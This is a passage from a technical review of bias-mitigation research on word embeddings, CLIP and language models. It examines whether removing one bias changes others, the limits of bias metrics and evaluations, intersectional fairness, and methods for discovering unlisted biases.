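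Their main tables score each edited model only on the bias category that the edit targeted. The tables show that the methods worked less consistently for race and religion than for gender, but they don't show whether removing gender bias changed racial or religious bias.

Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, measured other bias categories. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments while limiting differences in error rates between groups. Higher numbers in the table mean larger differences in error rates.

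| Training | Gender bias | Race bias | Religion bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
| Debiased for gender | 5.5 | 47.8 | 26.5 |
| Debiased for race | 7.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 |
| Debiased for religion | 11.3 | 66.5 | 26.4 |

Debiasing for gender reduced religious bias as much as debiasing for religion did, but debiasing for religion slightly increased gender and race bias. Overall accuracy rose from 85% to between 89% and 90% in all three debiased classifiers, so better accuracy alone cannot explain why race bias fell in only two of them.

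These classifiers did not use projection. When Cheng and colleagues applied hard debiasing to word vectors, removing one bias barely changed the others. For example, removing gender bias changed the average cosine distance between racial terms and stereotyped words from 0.892 to 0.894. Such averages can hide differences between groups, so this is weak evidence that projection has no side effects.

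The order of the edits mattered more. Removing race from the original vectors raised the distance to 0.925, but removing gender first and then race left it at 0.892. Removing both subspaces together gave 0.924. If the two subspaces were nearly perpendicular, removing gender first should hardly have changed the effect of removing race.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) report the clearest success on target biases. They asked language models whether to interview job applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. The models showed little bias when given simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate. Adding details such as a company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% made interview rates differ by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants.

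The researchers then edited four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. At every layer and token, they set the components along the race and gender directions to a neutral value b:

h′ = h − (h · c − b)c.

The neutral value is halfway between the two groups' averages. Setting the component to this value can change the hidden state much less than setting it to zero. Suppose the component averages 11 for one group and 9 for the other, in hidden states of length 20. Setting it to zero removes about 30% of the squared length for the first group and 20% for the second, and most of what it removes is common to both groups. Setting it to 10 moves each group's average by only 1.

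In early tests, setting the components to zero left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Chand and colleagues also set components to zero, which may have contributed to the loss of coherence in their experiment.

With the neutral value, differences in interview rates typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. The edit also worked when an applicant's race could be inferred only from a college affiliation, even though the directions came from a separate set of synthetic examples.

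Karvonen and Marks checked for two side effects. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma-3 models. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. Neither check would reveal a new bias on another attribute. For example, if the acceptance rate fell from 30% to 25% for older applicants and rose from 30% to 35% for an equal number of younger ones, the average would stay at 30%.

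The tests did not cover bias by age, disability or pregnancy, or for racial groups other than Black and White. The edits removed race and gender together, so the results do not show how removing one affects the other.

### Cross-category tests from 2026

Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested this more directly in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote conversations that hinted at two of a user's attributes, such as race and gender, and ended by asking for five film recommendations. They found a direction for each attribute by averaging the differences between hidden states in conversations with and without the hints. Before removing one direction, they made it perpendicular to the other. They then counted how many of the recommended films were stereotypically associated with each attribute.

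Content linked to the target attribute fell significantly in seven of the 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target. In three of those, content linked to the other attribute did not change. For example, removing gender from Mistral-7B lowered the share of gender-associated films by 16.9 percentage points and changed the share of race-associated films by only 0.4 points.

Results in other cases were mixed. In Qwen3-8B, race- and age-associated content fell together, by 13.0 and 10.4 points. In Mistral-7B, removing age lowered age-associated content by 2.4 points and significantly raised gender-associated content by 2.7. This increase is what one would expect if suppressing one bias strengthened another, and it occurred even though the two directions were perpendicular.

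For each case, Yan and colleagues report results at the strength that reduced the target content most, up to 5, so not all the results come from ordinary projection. In Qwen3-8B, removing race at strength 5 lowered race-associated content by up to 12.8 points, while removing a random direction changed it by 0.1. At strength 1, MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original in all three models. The film counts measure associations, not harm, since recommending children's films to a child may be appropriate.

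Two papers on methods other than projection report that reducing some biases also reduced others. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports improved CrowS-Pairs scores for nationality, religion and physical appearance after debiasing only gender and race. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B on gender bias reduced bias in every other category tested.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found a more mixed pattern in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to choose unbiased answers to BBQ questions about gender, then tested them on other attributes. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute. But when the text did not give the answer and "unknown" was correct, the three models' accuracy fell by 11.0, 14.3 and 2.4 points on questions about physical appearance and rose by 6.6, 11.6 and 1.5 points on questions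 about race.

The falls in accuracy may mean that the models answered more often, rather than that they stereotyped more. Every wrong answer to an unanswerable question lowers accuracy, whether or not it matches a stereotype. When the text did give the answer, accuracy on physical appearance rose by 25.1, 20.3 and 8.8 points, so the models had probably become less likely to withhold an answer on this topic.

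Li and colleagues show that the same problem can make an edit look better than it is. BBQ's bias score for unanswerable questions is

bias score = a(2p − 1),

where a is the share of questions the model answers with something other than "unknown" and p is the share of those answers that match the stereotype. If a model answers 90% of the questions and 60% of its answers are stereotyped, the score is 0.18. If it answers only 45%, the score halves to 0.09 with no change in which group it favours.

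In Qwen2.5-7B, their edit lowered this score in all 11 categories they tested. On questions with a clear answer, where the score ignores "unknown" responses, it fell in only eight categories. The score for religion rose from 0.017 to 0.075.

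## Why an unlisted bias does not show up in evaluation

Gerych and colleagues warn that an increase in bias "can go unobserved during evaluation" because nobody can list every possible bias. Their reasoning depends on four premises:

1. A metric that compares groups needs to know which group each person or image belongs to.
2. Datasets have labels for only a few attributes.
3. An edit aimed at one concept can change an embedding's relation to many others.
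4. Most debiasing papers measure bias only on the concept they edited.

If all four premises are true, an edit can increase an unlisted bias without changing any reported figure. We cannot tell from the premises how often this happens, and a decrease would be just as hard to see.

### Group labels and their coverage

The demographic parity gap requires a group label for every image. A model can predict the labels, as CLIP did for race in the CelebA experiments, but someone must still name the concept and its groups. Labeling errors can also shrink the measured gap. If a classifier mislabels 10% of the images in each of two groups, a gap of 0.40 is measured as 0.40 × (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.32. The cosine bias test itself needs no image labels, but it does need a direction for each group.

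Most face datasets cover few attributes. Zhao and colleagues note that FairFace labels only race, gender and age. CelebA labels details as specific as nose shape but does not label race.

A label can also be too coarse to reveal a bias. In *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that existing face datasets have a single "Indian" group. They collected 7,200 images, divided equally among India's 28 states and 8 union territories, and between men and women. When they searched these images for "Indian person", a few states, including Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu, dominated the top 500 results. With FairFace's labels, all 500 people would have counted as Indian, and this skew would not have been visible.

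The researchers then used INLP to remove directions that distinguish the states. They report that differences in the states' average similarity to the query fell by about 37%. Their detailed results are less reliable, since they include reductions of more than 400% in a score that cannot fall below zero. The example still supports the second premise, because measuring this bias required a new dataset even after someone had thought to look for it.

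### How many relations an edit changes

A single projection changes almost every cosine similarity of an embedding. It changes the embedding's inner product with every direction that is not perpendicular to the removed component. It also shortens the embedding, which changes its cosine similarity to most perpendicular directions.

Most of these directions do not represent anything a person could name, and many of the changes are tiny. But the argument holds if even one concept that matters changes noticeably, as happened in the image searches that removed one concept and measured another.

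### What debiasing papers measure

Chand and colleagues write that researchers often overlook untargeted biases when they evaluate debiasing methods. The table below lists nine papers as a check on this claim, including two introduced here. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) train a module that removes social attributes from both image and text embeddings. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) edit word vectors along two general dimensions of stereotypes, warmth and competence, so they do not need to find a separate direction for each social group.

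| Paper | Year | Concepts edited | Concepts with a bias measure | Test for side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 2016 | Gender | Gender | Task accuracy: word similarity and analogies |
| Prost and colleagues | 2019 | Gender | Gender | Task accuracy: occupations |
| Meade and colleagues (main tables) | 2021 | Gender, race or religion | The edited concept | Task accuracy: language modelling |
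| Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | Gender, age and race, singly or together | The edited concepts | Task accuracy: image labelling and search |
| Chand and colleagues | 2025 | Gender, profession, race or religion | All four | Held-out named concepts, and coherence |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 | Gender, race or age | The edited concept | Held-out named concepts (classifier accuracy only), and task accuracy |
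| Kocadag and colleagues | 2026 | Warmth and competence | None | Task accuracy: word neighbourhoods and analogies |
| Mohsin and colleagues | 2026 | Indian state or territory | Indian state or territory | Task accuracy: general image benchmarks |
| Gerych and colleagues | 2026 | One of several, such as gender or dog background | The edited concept and at least one other | Held-out named concepts, and task accuracy |

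All nine papers tested for some side effect, but six looked only at accuracy or similar measures of usefulness. The other three held out concepts that their datasets already labelled. The nine are not a random sample. Two of them, by Chand and colleagues and by Gerych and colleagues, set out to study side effects, so the table may make such tests look more common than they are. But the table also leaves out several language-model papers that measured other categories.

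Summary scores can have the same blind spot. Zhang and colleagues rank debiasing methods by

score = 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/e^(−skew)),

where accuracy is measured on ImageNet and skew is the largest over-representation of any group within the edited attribute. If an edit doubled the bias on another attribute, its score would stay the same.

### Overall accuracy can hide a loss

One objection is that a serious side effect would also lower a model's general accuracy. But gains for most people can hide a large loss for a few. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of people, and 5% of them belong to a group that nobody has labelled, such as wheelchair users. An edit lowers accuracy in this group from 90% to 71% and raises it for everyone else from 90% to 91%. Overall accuracy is then

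0.05 × 71% + 0.95 × 91% = 90%,

the same as before.

Even without gains elsewhere, the loss could be hard to detect. A 10-point fall in accuracy for the same group would lower overall accuracy by only 0.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.6 points that Zhao and colleagues report for CLIP's accuracy in recognising occupations.

Losses and gains also offset each other in real experiments, such as when Khani and Liang removed the earring input from their lipstick classifier. The hair-colour test of Gerych and colleagues may be a milder example. After they projected out gender, accuracy in the worst age group fell by 2.3 points, and the accuracy gap for age widened by 3.5 points. If there were only two age groups and the same one had lower accuracy before and after, the other group gained 1.2 points. Average accuracy would then have stayed the same if about a third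 of the people were in the group that lost accuracy.

Many accuracy tests have little to do with people. Zhang et al. and Mohsin et al. both use ImageNet, an object-recognition test. A model could start treating people less equally without its ImageNet score changing. So although a large fall in accuracy is good evidence of damage, stable accuracy is weak evidence that no group is treated worse.

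### Intersections of listed attributes

Even if researchers labeled every important attribute, checking them one at a time could miss bias against groups defined by a combination of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but rejects every Black woman and every white man.

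Projection can produce the same pattern in a search. Suppose the race component of a query adds 0.3 to the scores of photographs of Black people and subtracts 0.3 from those of white people, and a second component adds 0.2 for Black men and white women and subtracts 0.2 for Black women and white men.

| Photograph | Score before | Score after removing race |
|---|---|---|
| Black man | 0.5 | 0.2 |
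| Black woman | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| White woman | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| White man | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Suppose also that the collection contains equal numbers of each group and the search returns the top half. Before the edit, all the results show Black people, so the demographic parity gap is 0.5 for race and 0 for gender. After the edit, the results show only Black men and white women. Both gaps are now zero, so the edit looks completely successful, although Black women and white men never appear.

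Real embeddings may have components of this kind. Sambandham and Schön added race and gender vectors and found similarities above 0.87, which leave up to 24% of the combined vector's squared length unexplained, although some of this could be noise.

Ten attributes with two values each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. If we also count groups defined by only some of the attributes, such as Black women of any age, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups. If a test set of 10,000 people were spread evenly over the full combinations, each combination would have about ten people. If a classifier accepts half of the people in such a group, the standard error of the measured acceptance rate is about 16 percentage points.

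Kearns and colleagues nevertheless write that the amount of data is not a large obstacle. This is because they weight each group's disparity by its size. Their condition for equal acceptance rates is

group's share of population × |overall acceptance rate − group's acceptance rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is the tolerance. For a group that makes up 1/1,024 of the population, the left side is always below 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.01, a classifier could reject everyone in that group and still pass. The condition thus gives little protection to small groups.

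It can also be hard to find the group with the largest violation. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding it is equivalent to predicting the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes, which is a standard learning problem. If a rule based on these attributes predicts the decisions well enough, it describes a group that the classifier treats differently. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can solve the problem in every case. A computer can easily check 1,024 groups one by one, so this limit matters mainly when there are many more attributes. Ordinary learning methods can also work well in practice. The researchers used linear regression to audit a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes.

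Checking pairs of attributes is much easier. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, which give 180 groups of about 2,500 members each in the test set above. These checks seem worthwhile because the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes follow-up experiments from 2019 in which common fairness methods often met their targets on single attributes but failed on intersections.

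But even a complete check of intersections covers only recorded attributes. Kearns and colleagues note that an auditor may not know that a company uses certain other data about people. An imperfect classifier also cannot be fair to every conceivable group, because one could always define a group as the people it gets wrong.

### Unreliable measures of listed biases

A test for a bias can give an inaccurate result. Many tests of word embeddings represent each concept by a list of seed words, so the score depends on which words the researcher chooses. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) evaluated methods of this kind, and *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) reproduced the evaluation.

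Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) report in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that most of the science nouns in an existing Spanish translation of WEAT, such as "ciencia" and "geometría", were grammatically feminine, as were most of the art nouns, such as "escultura" and "novela". Words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings, so the test partly measured grammar. The researchers replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

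"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in applications. The researchers trained word2vec and fastText vectors and increased or reduced their bias. They then used the vectors to train systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to or detect hate speech, and compared each system's precision and recall across groups. Over hundreds of trained models, they found no relationship that held in every setting. In the pronoun task, WEAT scores and application bias were moderately positively correlated with word2vec but not significantly correlated with fastText. In Spanish hate speech detection, there was no overall positive correlation for either gender bias or bias against migrants.

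The choice of embedding program could reverse the direction of bias. Before any edits, English hate-speech detectors based on fastText were 10 points more precise for hate speech aimed at men than at women, while detectors based on word2vec were 4 points less precise for hate speech aimed at men.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test projection in these experiments. They expected it to lower WEAT scores without changing application bias, because it leaves words with much the same neighbours.

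Later papers suggest that part of the mismatch came from using different words in the two measurements. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for the pronoun task but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was 0, the pronoun system had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

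Research on language models has also produced mixed results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five models and found that a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with gender bias in predicting occupations from biographies, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. Five models are too few for a precise estimate. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment that had found strong correlations, but found almost none (r² = 0.025) when it measured bias in the models' representations on a different dataset from the one used for the application.

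Embedding scores therefore seem most useful when researchers match the test words to a particular bias in a particular application, which they cannot do for a bias that nobody has identified. Because the link is weak, an increase in cosine bias on an unlisted concept might also have no practical effect. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also notes that a bias score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

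Even direct measurements of search results can conflict on whether debiasing reduced bias in the target concept. Zhang and colleagues tested the projection method of Chuang and colleagues on ViT-B/16, another version of CLIP. Removing gender lowered the largest over-representation score from 0.218 to 0.161 on FairFace, but raised it from 0.114 to 0.179 on UTKFace, another set of face photographs. A second score, which reflects the average advantage rather than the largest, fell from 0.080 to 0.062 on UTKFace. The conclusion could therefore depend on which dataset or score an evaluation used.

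### A bound that needs no labels

Researchers can limit how much an edit changes an embedding's cosine similarities without naming any concept. Let v̂ and v̂′ be the old and new embeddings, both rescaled to length 1, and let d be any direction of length 1. The similarity to d changes by (v̂′ − v̂) · d. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|cos(v′, d) − cos(v, d)| ≤ ‖v̂′ − v̂‖.

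This holds for every direction, including those nobody has identified. If projection removes a share s, the right side equals √(2 − 2√(1 − s)).

Projecting the background out of the loyal-dog query v̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.48, 0, 0.64) moves it by 0.63, to v̂′ = (0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.8). WRING moves the query by 0.46. The next table adds a tighter bound for concepts perpendicular to the background subspace. This bound depends only on the part of v̂′ − v̂ outside that subspace.

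| Edit | Maximum change, any direction | Maximum change, perpendicular direction | Actual change for labradors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full projection | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Difference-only projection | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| WRING | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

Difference-only projection has the lowest general bound because it moves the query the shortest distance that makes it equally similar to indoor and outdoor scenes. WRING moves the query slightly further but keeps all of the movement inside the background subspace, so it is safer for concepts perpendicular to that subspace. Difference-only projection has the better guarantee if an unlisted concept might overlap the background.

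The bound can be far above the typical change. For a random direction in a space of 512 dimensions, the typical change is the distance divided by √512, which is about 0.03 for full projection in this example. But if 1,000 unlisted concepts pointed in random directions, the largest change would typically be nearly 0.10. Real concepts are not random directions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

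The change in cosine bias between two groups is at most the distance multiplied by ‖d₁ − d₂‖, the distance between the two group directions. In the Waterbirds example, we assumed that the group prompts have a similarity of 0.8, which makes ‖d₁ − d₂‖ about 0.63. For any concept whose groups have the same similarity, removing both background prompts could change the bias by up to 0.53. Removing only their difference could change it by at most 0.09, about as much as the larger background bias in that example.

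### Why the bound does not limit harm

Small changes in similarity can greatly change search results. If an edit can change each image's similarity to the query by up to 0.14, the top ten results are guaranteed to stay the same only if the tenth image originally scored at least 0.28 more than the eleventh. In a large collection, neighbouring scores are usually much closer than this. If many images of one group score just below the cut-off, a tiny change could bring them into the results.

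Classification can be sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. In CLIP, a change of 0.02 in the difference between two labels' similarities can raise one label's probability from 50% to 88%. A retrained classifier can amplify a small change even more by giving a large weight to a feature that the edit barely changed. But a large change may be harmless if no application depends on the directions that changed.

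Alavi offers a guarantee about prediction errors instead. It uses edits that should not affect the correct label, such as replacing the background of a photograph. An automatic validator checks the edited images, and people audit a sample of those it accepts. If we ignore sampling error, the guarantee is

error on new data ≤ current error + largest value of [share of predictions that change / (1 − share of accepted edits that are invalid)].

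The bound uses the largest value across the types of edit. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5%, new backgrounds change 4% of its predictions, and 10% of the accepted edits accidentally alter the main object. The bound is then 5% + 4%/0.9 = 9.4%. The calculation needs correct task labels but no group labels. However, the guarantee covers only the kinds of change that the edits produce, so a bound based on new backgrounds does not cover the effect of watermarks. It also assumes that the validator is not biased towards some kinds of image.

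### Data that cannot reveal which feature is a shortcut

Even complete data on inputs and labels may not reveal which associations are shortcuts. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with two features that predict a label. Suppose the features are the shape and colour of a digit, and the data combine equal numbers of examples from two places. Overall, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. Two different explanations fit these data:

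- Shape is reliable and matches the label 75% of the time in both places. Colour is a shortcut that matches it 80% of the time in one place and 90% in the other.
- Colour is reliable and matches the label 85% of the time in both places. Shape is a shortcut that matches it 80% of the time in one place and 70% in the other.

Once the examples are mixed, each combination of shape, colour and label is as common under one explanation as under the other. An algorithm given only the mixed data therefore cannot identify which feature will remain reliable elsewhere.

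Lin and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Shape was the reliable feature in one dataset and colour in the other. The remaining feature was the shortcut, and it matched the label in only 10% of the test images. They compared ordinary training with three methods designed to avoid shortcuts. One was EIIL, which Li and colleagues also tested on UrbanCars. Another, learning from failures, concentrates on examples that a simpler model gets wrong. The third, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features that predict the label equally well in every data source, and it was the only method that was given the source of each example.

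| Method | Test accuracy when shape is reliable | Test accuracy when colour is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method without information about the source did well on one dataset and badly on the other. EIIL succeeded when shape was reliable because its assumptions happened to fit that case. The researchers also prove the result in general. For any data generated by a process of this kind, a different process with different reliable features could have produced exactly the same distribution.

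Researchers can still measure an association once they have named it, but they cannot tell from the mixed data alone whether it is a shortcut or a legitimate basis for prediction. Lin and colleagues propose using extra information that often comes with the data, such as the time or location of each example. This helps only if the shortcut's reliability varies with that information. Researchers who run an open-ended search for biases likewise need some outside knowledge to decide which of the associations they find are harmful.

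## Ways to search for biases without a list

Several methods generate candidate biases instead of testing for ones that researchers have named. A bias links a group of people or images to something else, such as an occupation or a predicted label. Some methods search for both the group and what it is linked to, while others fix one and search for the other.

### Clustering names and words

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, search for both sides in word vectors. Their algorithm needs only the vectors and a list of names, for which they used first names from US birth records. It has four steps:

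1. Remove names such as "May" and "Virginia", whose vectors mostly reflect other meanings.
2. Use k-means to sort the remaining names into 12 groups and the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food and occupations.
3. Within each category, match every word to the closest name group, then pick the three words most strongly associated with each group.
4. Test whether each association is stronger than chance would produce.

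The strength of an association is

(x − μ) · (a − a₀),

where x is the average vector of the names in the group, μ is the average across all groups, a is the average of the three words and a₀ is the average of their category. For the test, the algorithm applies the same random rotation to all the name vectors. This breaks any link between names and words but keeps the names' positions relative to one another. The algorithm then picks the best three words again, because the best three out of hundreds would score well even by chance. The p-value is the share of 10,000 rotations that score at least as high as the real vectors. A correction for multiple tests keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%.

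The researchers checked whether the associations matched human stereotypes by showing crowd workers the words from the 12 strongest tests. The workers chose the name group that society would associate with each set of words, from about eight options on average.

| Word vectors | Significant associations | Matched the workers' most common choice | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
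| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

GloVe had the most associations but the lowest agreement with the workers, so the number of associations is a poor measure of harm. Many associations are harmless, such as the one between Israeli names and "kosher", "hummus" and "bagel".

The Israeli names formed their own group, which the researchers say one might not think to define in advance. However, no group of first names corresponded to Asian Americans, even when the researchers increased the number of groups. Such a group appeared only when they used surnames. The method can also miss small minorities and any group whose members don't have distinctive names.

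### Many words, few groups

In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fix the groups and vary the words. Their taxonomy, SO-B-IT, contains 374 words in ten categories, including occupation, religion, health and criminal justice. They took words from earlier studies and asked GPT-3.5 for more, keeping about 40% of its suggestions. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete and has a Western focus.

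They turned each word into a caption, such as "a photo of an ambitious person", and retrieved the 100 closest photographs from FairFace. They measured bias by normalised entropy,

−Σ p ln p / ln G,

where G is the number of groups and p is each group's share of the results. The measure is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the results come from one group. A 90–10 split between two genders gives 0.47.

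In tests of four versions of CLIP with SO-B-IT, gender bias was strongest for occupations, and racial bias was strongest for religion, politics and education. In one version, more than half of the results for "homemaker" showed Indian women, compared with the 7% expected from an even split across seven races and two genders. Checking race and gender separately could have missed this concentration. But SO-B-IT can find biases only between groups that FairFace labels.

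### Keywords from a classifier's mistakes

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the images a classifier gets wrong. A captioning model describes these images, and a standard algorithm extracts common keywords from the captions. CLIP then scores each keyword by its average similarity to the misclassified images minus its average similarity to correctly classified images of the same class.

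For water birds in Waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85, while "bird" scored close to 0 because it fits both sets of images. Across keywords, the score had a correlation of −0.95 with the classifier's accuracy on matching images, so the classifier tended to be less accurate on images that matched high-scoring keywords.

The method also found biases outside the usual test sets. An ImageNet classifier performed poorly on images of wardrobes whose captions mentioned a "cave" and images of stoves whose captions mentioned "fire", both typical of photographs from low-income countries. CLIP often labelled ants as bees when the caption mentioned a "flower".

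The results depend partly on the captioning model. All five models the researchers compared produced "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one produced "lake" and "rainforest". That model missed "ocean" and "boat", which three or four of the others found. Captioning models may also describe medical and satellite images poorly.

### Biases proposed by language models

OpenBias (D'Incà et al., 2024) looks for biases in text-to-image models. It proposes possible biases for each caption and discards those it classifies as part of the caption. *MineTheGap* (2025), which searches for prompts that lead to biased images, reports that OpenBias proposed only 19 distinct biases for 200 such prompts. For a caption about a hedgehog in a rattan basket, OpenBias proposed the type of animal and the basket's material but discarded both.

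*AutoDebias* (2025) compares OpenBias with its own method on images that human annotators selected for showing particular biases. OpenBias detected the biases with 31.1% accuracy and AutoDebias with 91.6%. The comparison favours AutoDebias because the benchmark includes details, such as sleeve tattoos, that OpenBias was not designed to detect.

*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) debiases CLIP using possible biases proposed by a language model. It gives the language model only the class names and asks which irrelevant features might be associated with them. The language model then writes scene descriptions that combine each class with each feature, such as a water bird in a forest. From these descriptions, PRISM learns a linear map that brings together scenes with the same class but different features and separates scenes with different classes but the same feature.

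A simpler version, PRISM-mini, projects out the whole span of the proposed features' embeddings. Each extra proposal can only increase the share removed, and with it the amplification factor. A mistaken proposal can therefore do harm even if the classifier never relied on that feature.

The table shows results for a large version of CLIP.

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
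|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 36.4% | 89.3% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5% | 92.6% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| PRISM | 84.2% | 93.6% | 84.0% | 86.9% |

These gains depend on the language model. On CelebA, PRISM's worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with GPT-4o but 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model. The last two are below the 72.8% that CLIP achieved without debiasing.

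PRISM also assumes that CLIP has similar biases for text and images. The researchers tested this by having CLIP classify written descriptions of birds in different locations. The lowest group accuracy was similar for text (33.1%) and images (38.3%), but the lowest-scoring group was different. CLIP's accuracy on images of the group with the lowest text accuracy was 87.6%. Testing on text can therefore identify the wrong group even when it gives a good estimate of how severe the bias is.

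PRISM needs no preset list of biases, but the researchers tested it only on known ones, background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. The results do not show whether it changed any other biases.

### Testing proposals by editing images

Alavi adds a causal test to the search. If a classifier relies on a feature, changing that feature should change the classifier's output. The procedure has five steps:

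1. Contrast. For each class, collect up to 200 held-out images that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, and the 500 training images that it classifies correctly with the most confidence.
2. Caption. A vision-language model describes every image in both sets.
3. Form hypotheses. CLIP scores each image for 220 to 325 concepts taken from the captions, and a statistical test finds those that differ between the two sets. A language model combines these differences with its own comparison of the captions. It drops properties of the object itself and keeps up to eight hypotheses per class.
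4. Edit. Remove the suspected feature from 100 confident images and add it to 100 difficult ones, or do the reverse if the feature is more common in the difficult set.
5. Test. Check whether the edits change the classifier's margin, its preference for the correct class, by more than irrelevant edits do.

If any hypothesis passes, the classifier is retrained on images in which the confirmed features vary at random, and the search starts again.

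Comparing difficult images with confident ones can reveal a bias that nobody listed in advance. In Waterbirds, 93% of the difficult land birds were over water, compared with none of the confident ones. The leading hypothesis for land birds was that difficult images were more likely to show "waterfront scenes". Changing the background of confident images lowered the margin by 9.9, while blurring them lowered it by 3.0.

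However, blurring and slight changes in brightness were too weak as controls. The first set of images has unusually low margins and the second has unusually high ones, so almost any large edit moves their margins towards the middle. In the first round, the test rejected none of the 89 hypotheses it could check. It also confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one land background with another.

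Alavi then required each edit to have a larger effect than a placebo of the same kind. None of 64 placebos passed this stricter test, and all the first-round edits still did. Alavi added this requirement after the results were known, so passing it is weaker evidence than passing a planned test.

### Supplied edits and generated edits

In one version of the experiment, researchers supply the possible edits: swapping the background, adding or removing a watermark, and swapping a second object. A language model matches each hypothesis to one of these edits or to none. This tests whether the search can select the right edit, but not whether it can generate one.

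In the other version, image-generation models make the edits from written instructions. The table gives worst-group accuracy for both versions, averaged over three runs, or over five where available for the first test set. The last column shows the best result from methods that use group labels.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Supplied edits | Generated edits | Best with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
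| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA hair colour | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one background per breed | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, several backgrounds per breed | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 44.1% |

With supplied edits, the procedure did better than every method that used group labels. With generated edits, it improved on ordinary training in five of the six tests but usually did worse than the best method that used group labels. ShortcutProbe, which uses neither group labels nor edits, also did better on Waterbirds (85.6%), UrbanCars (88.5%) and CelebA (82.4%).

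The generated edits rarely damaged the main object, but many left the shortcut in place. On the bird and car images, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. In a pilot, none of the three editing methods could reliably add or remove a watermark.

On CelebA, an automatic check rejected the direct edit for gender because it often seemed to change the person or their hair colour. One run kept only the hypothesis "beard" and an irrelevant one about sports stadiums, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%. The other two runs kept no hypotheses.

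Alavi also tested a search that did not use language. A neural network learned to edit images in ways that changed the classifier's output, while CLIP checked that the main object was still recognisable. The network often painted over the object, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. When a perfect check replaced CLIP, the network found almost no useful edits and never learned to swap a background.

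### What a search can miss

A search based on a classifier's mistakes can miss a shortcut that predicts the label as well in the held-out images as in the training images, because relying on that shortcut causes few errors. In the harder Spawrious test, the held-out images came from the same distribution as the training images, and the classifier made at most five errors per class. One run confirmed "lush, tropical background" but none of the locations on the list of expected answers.

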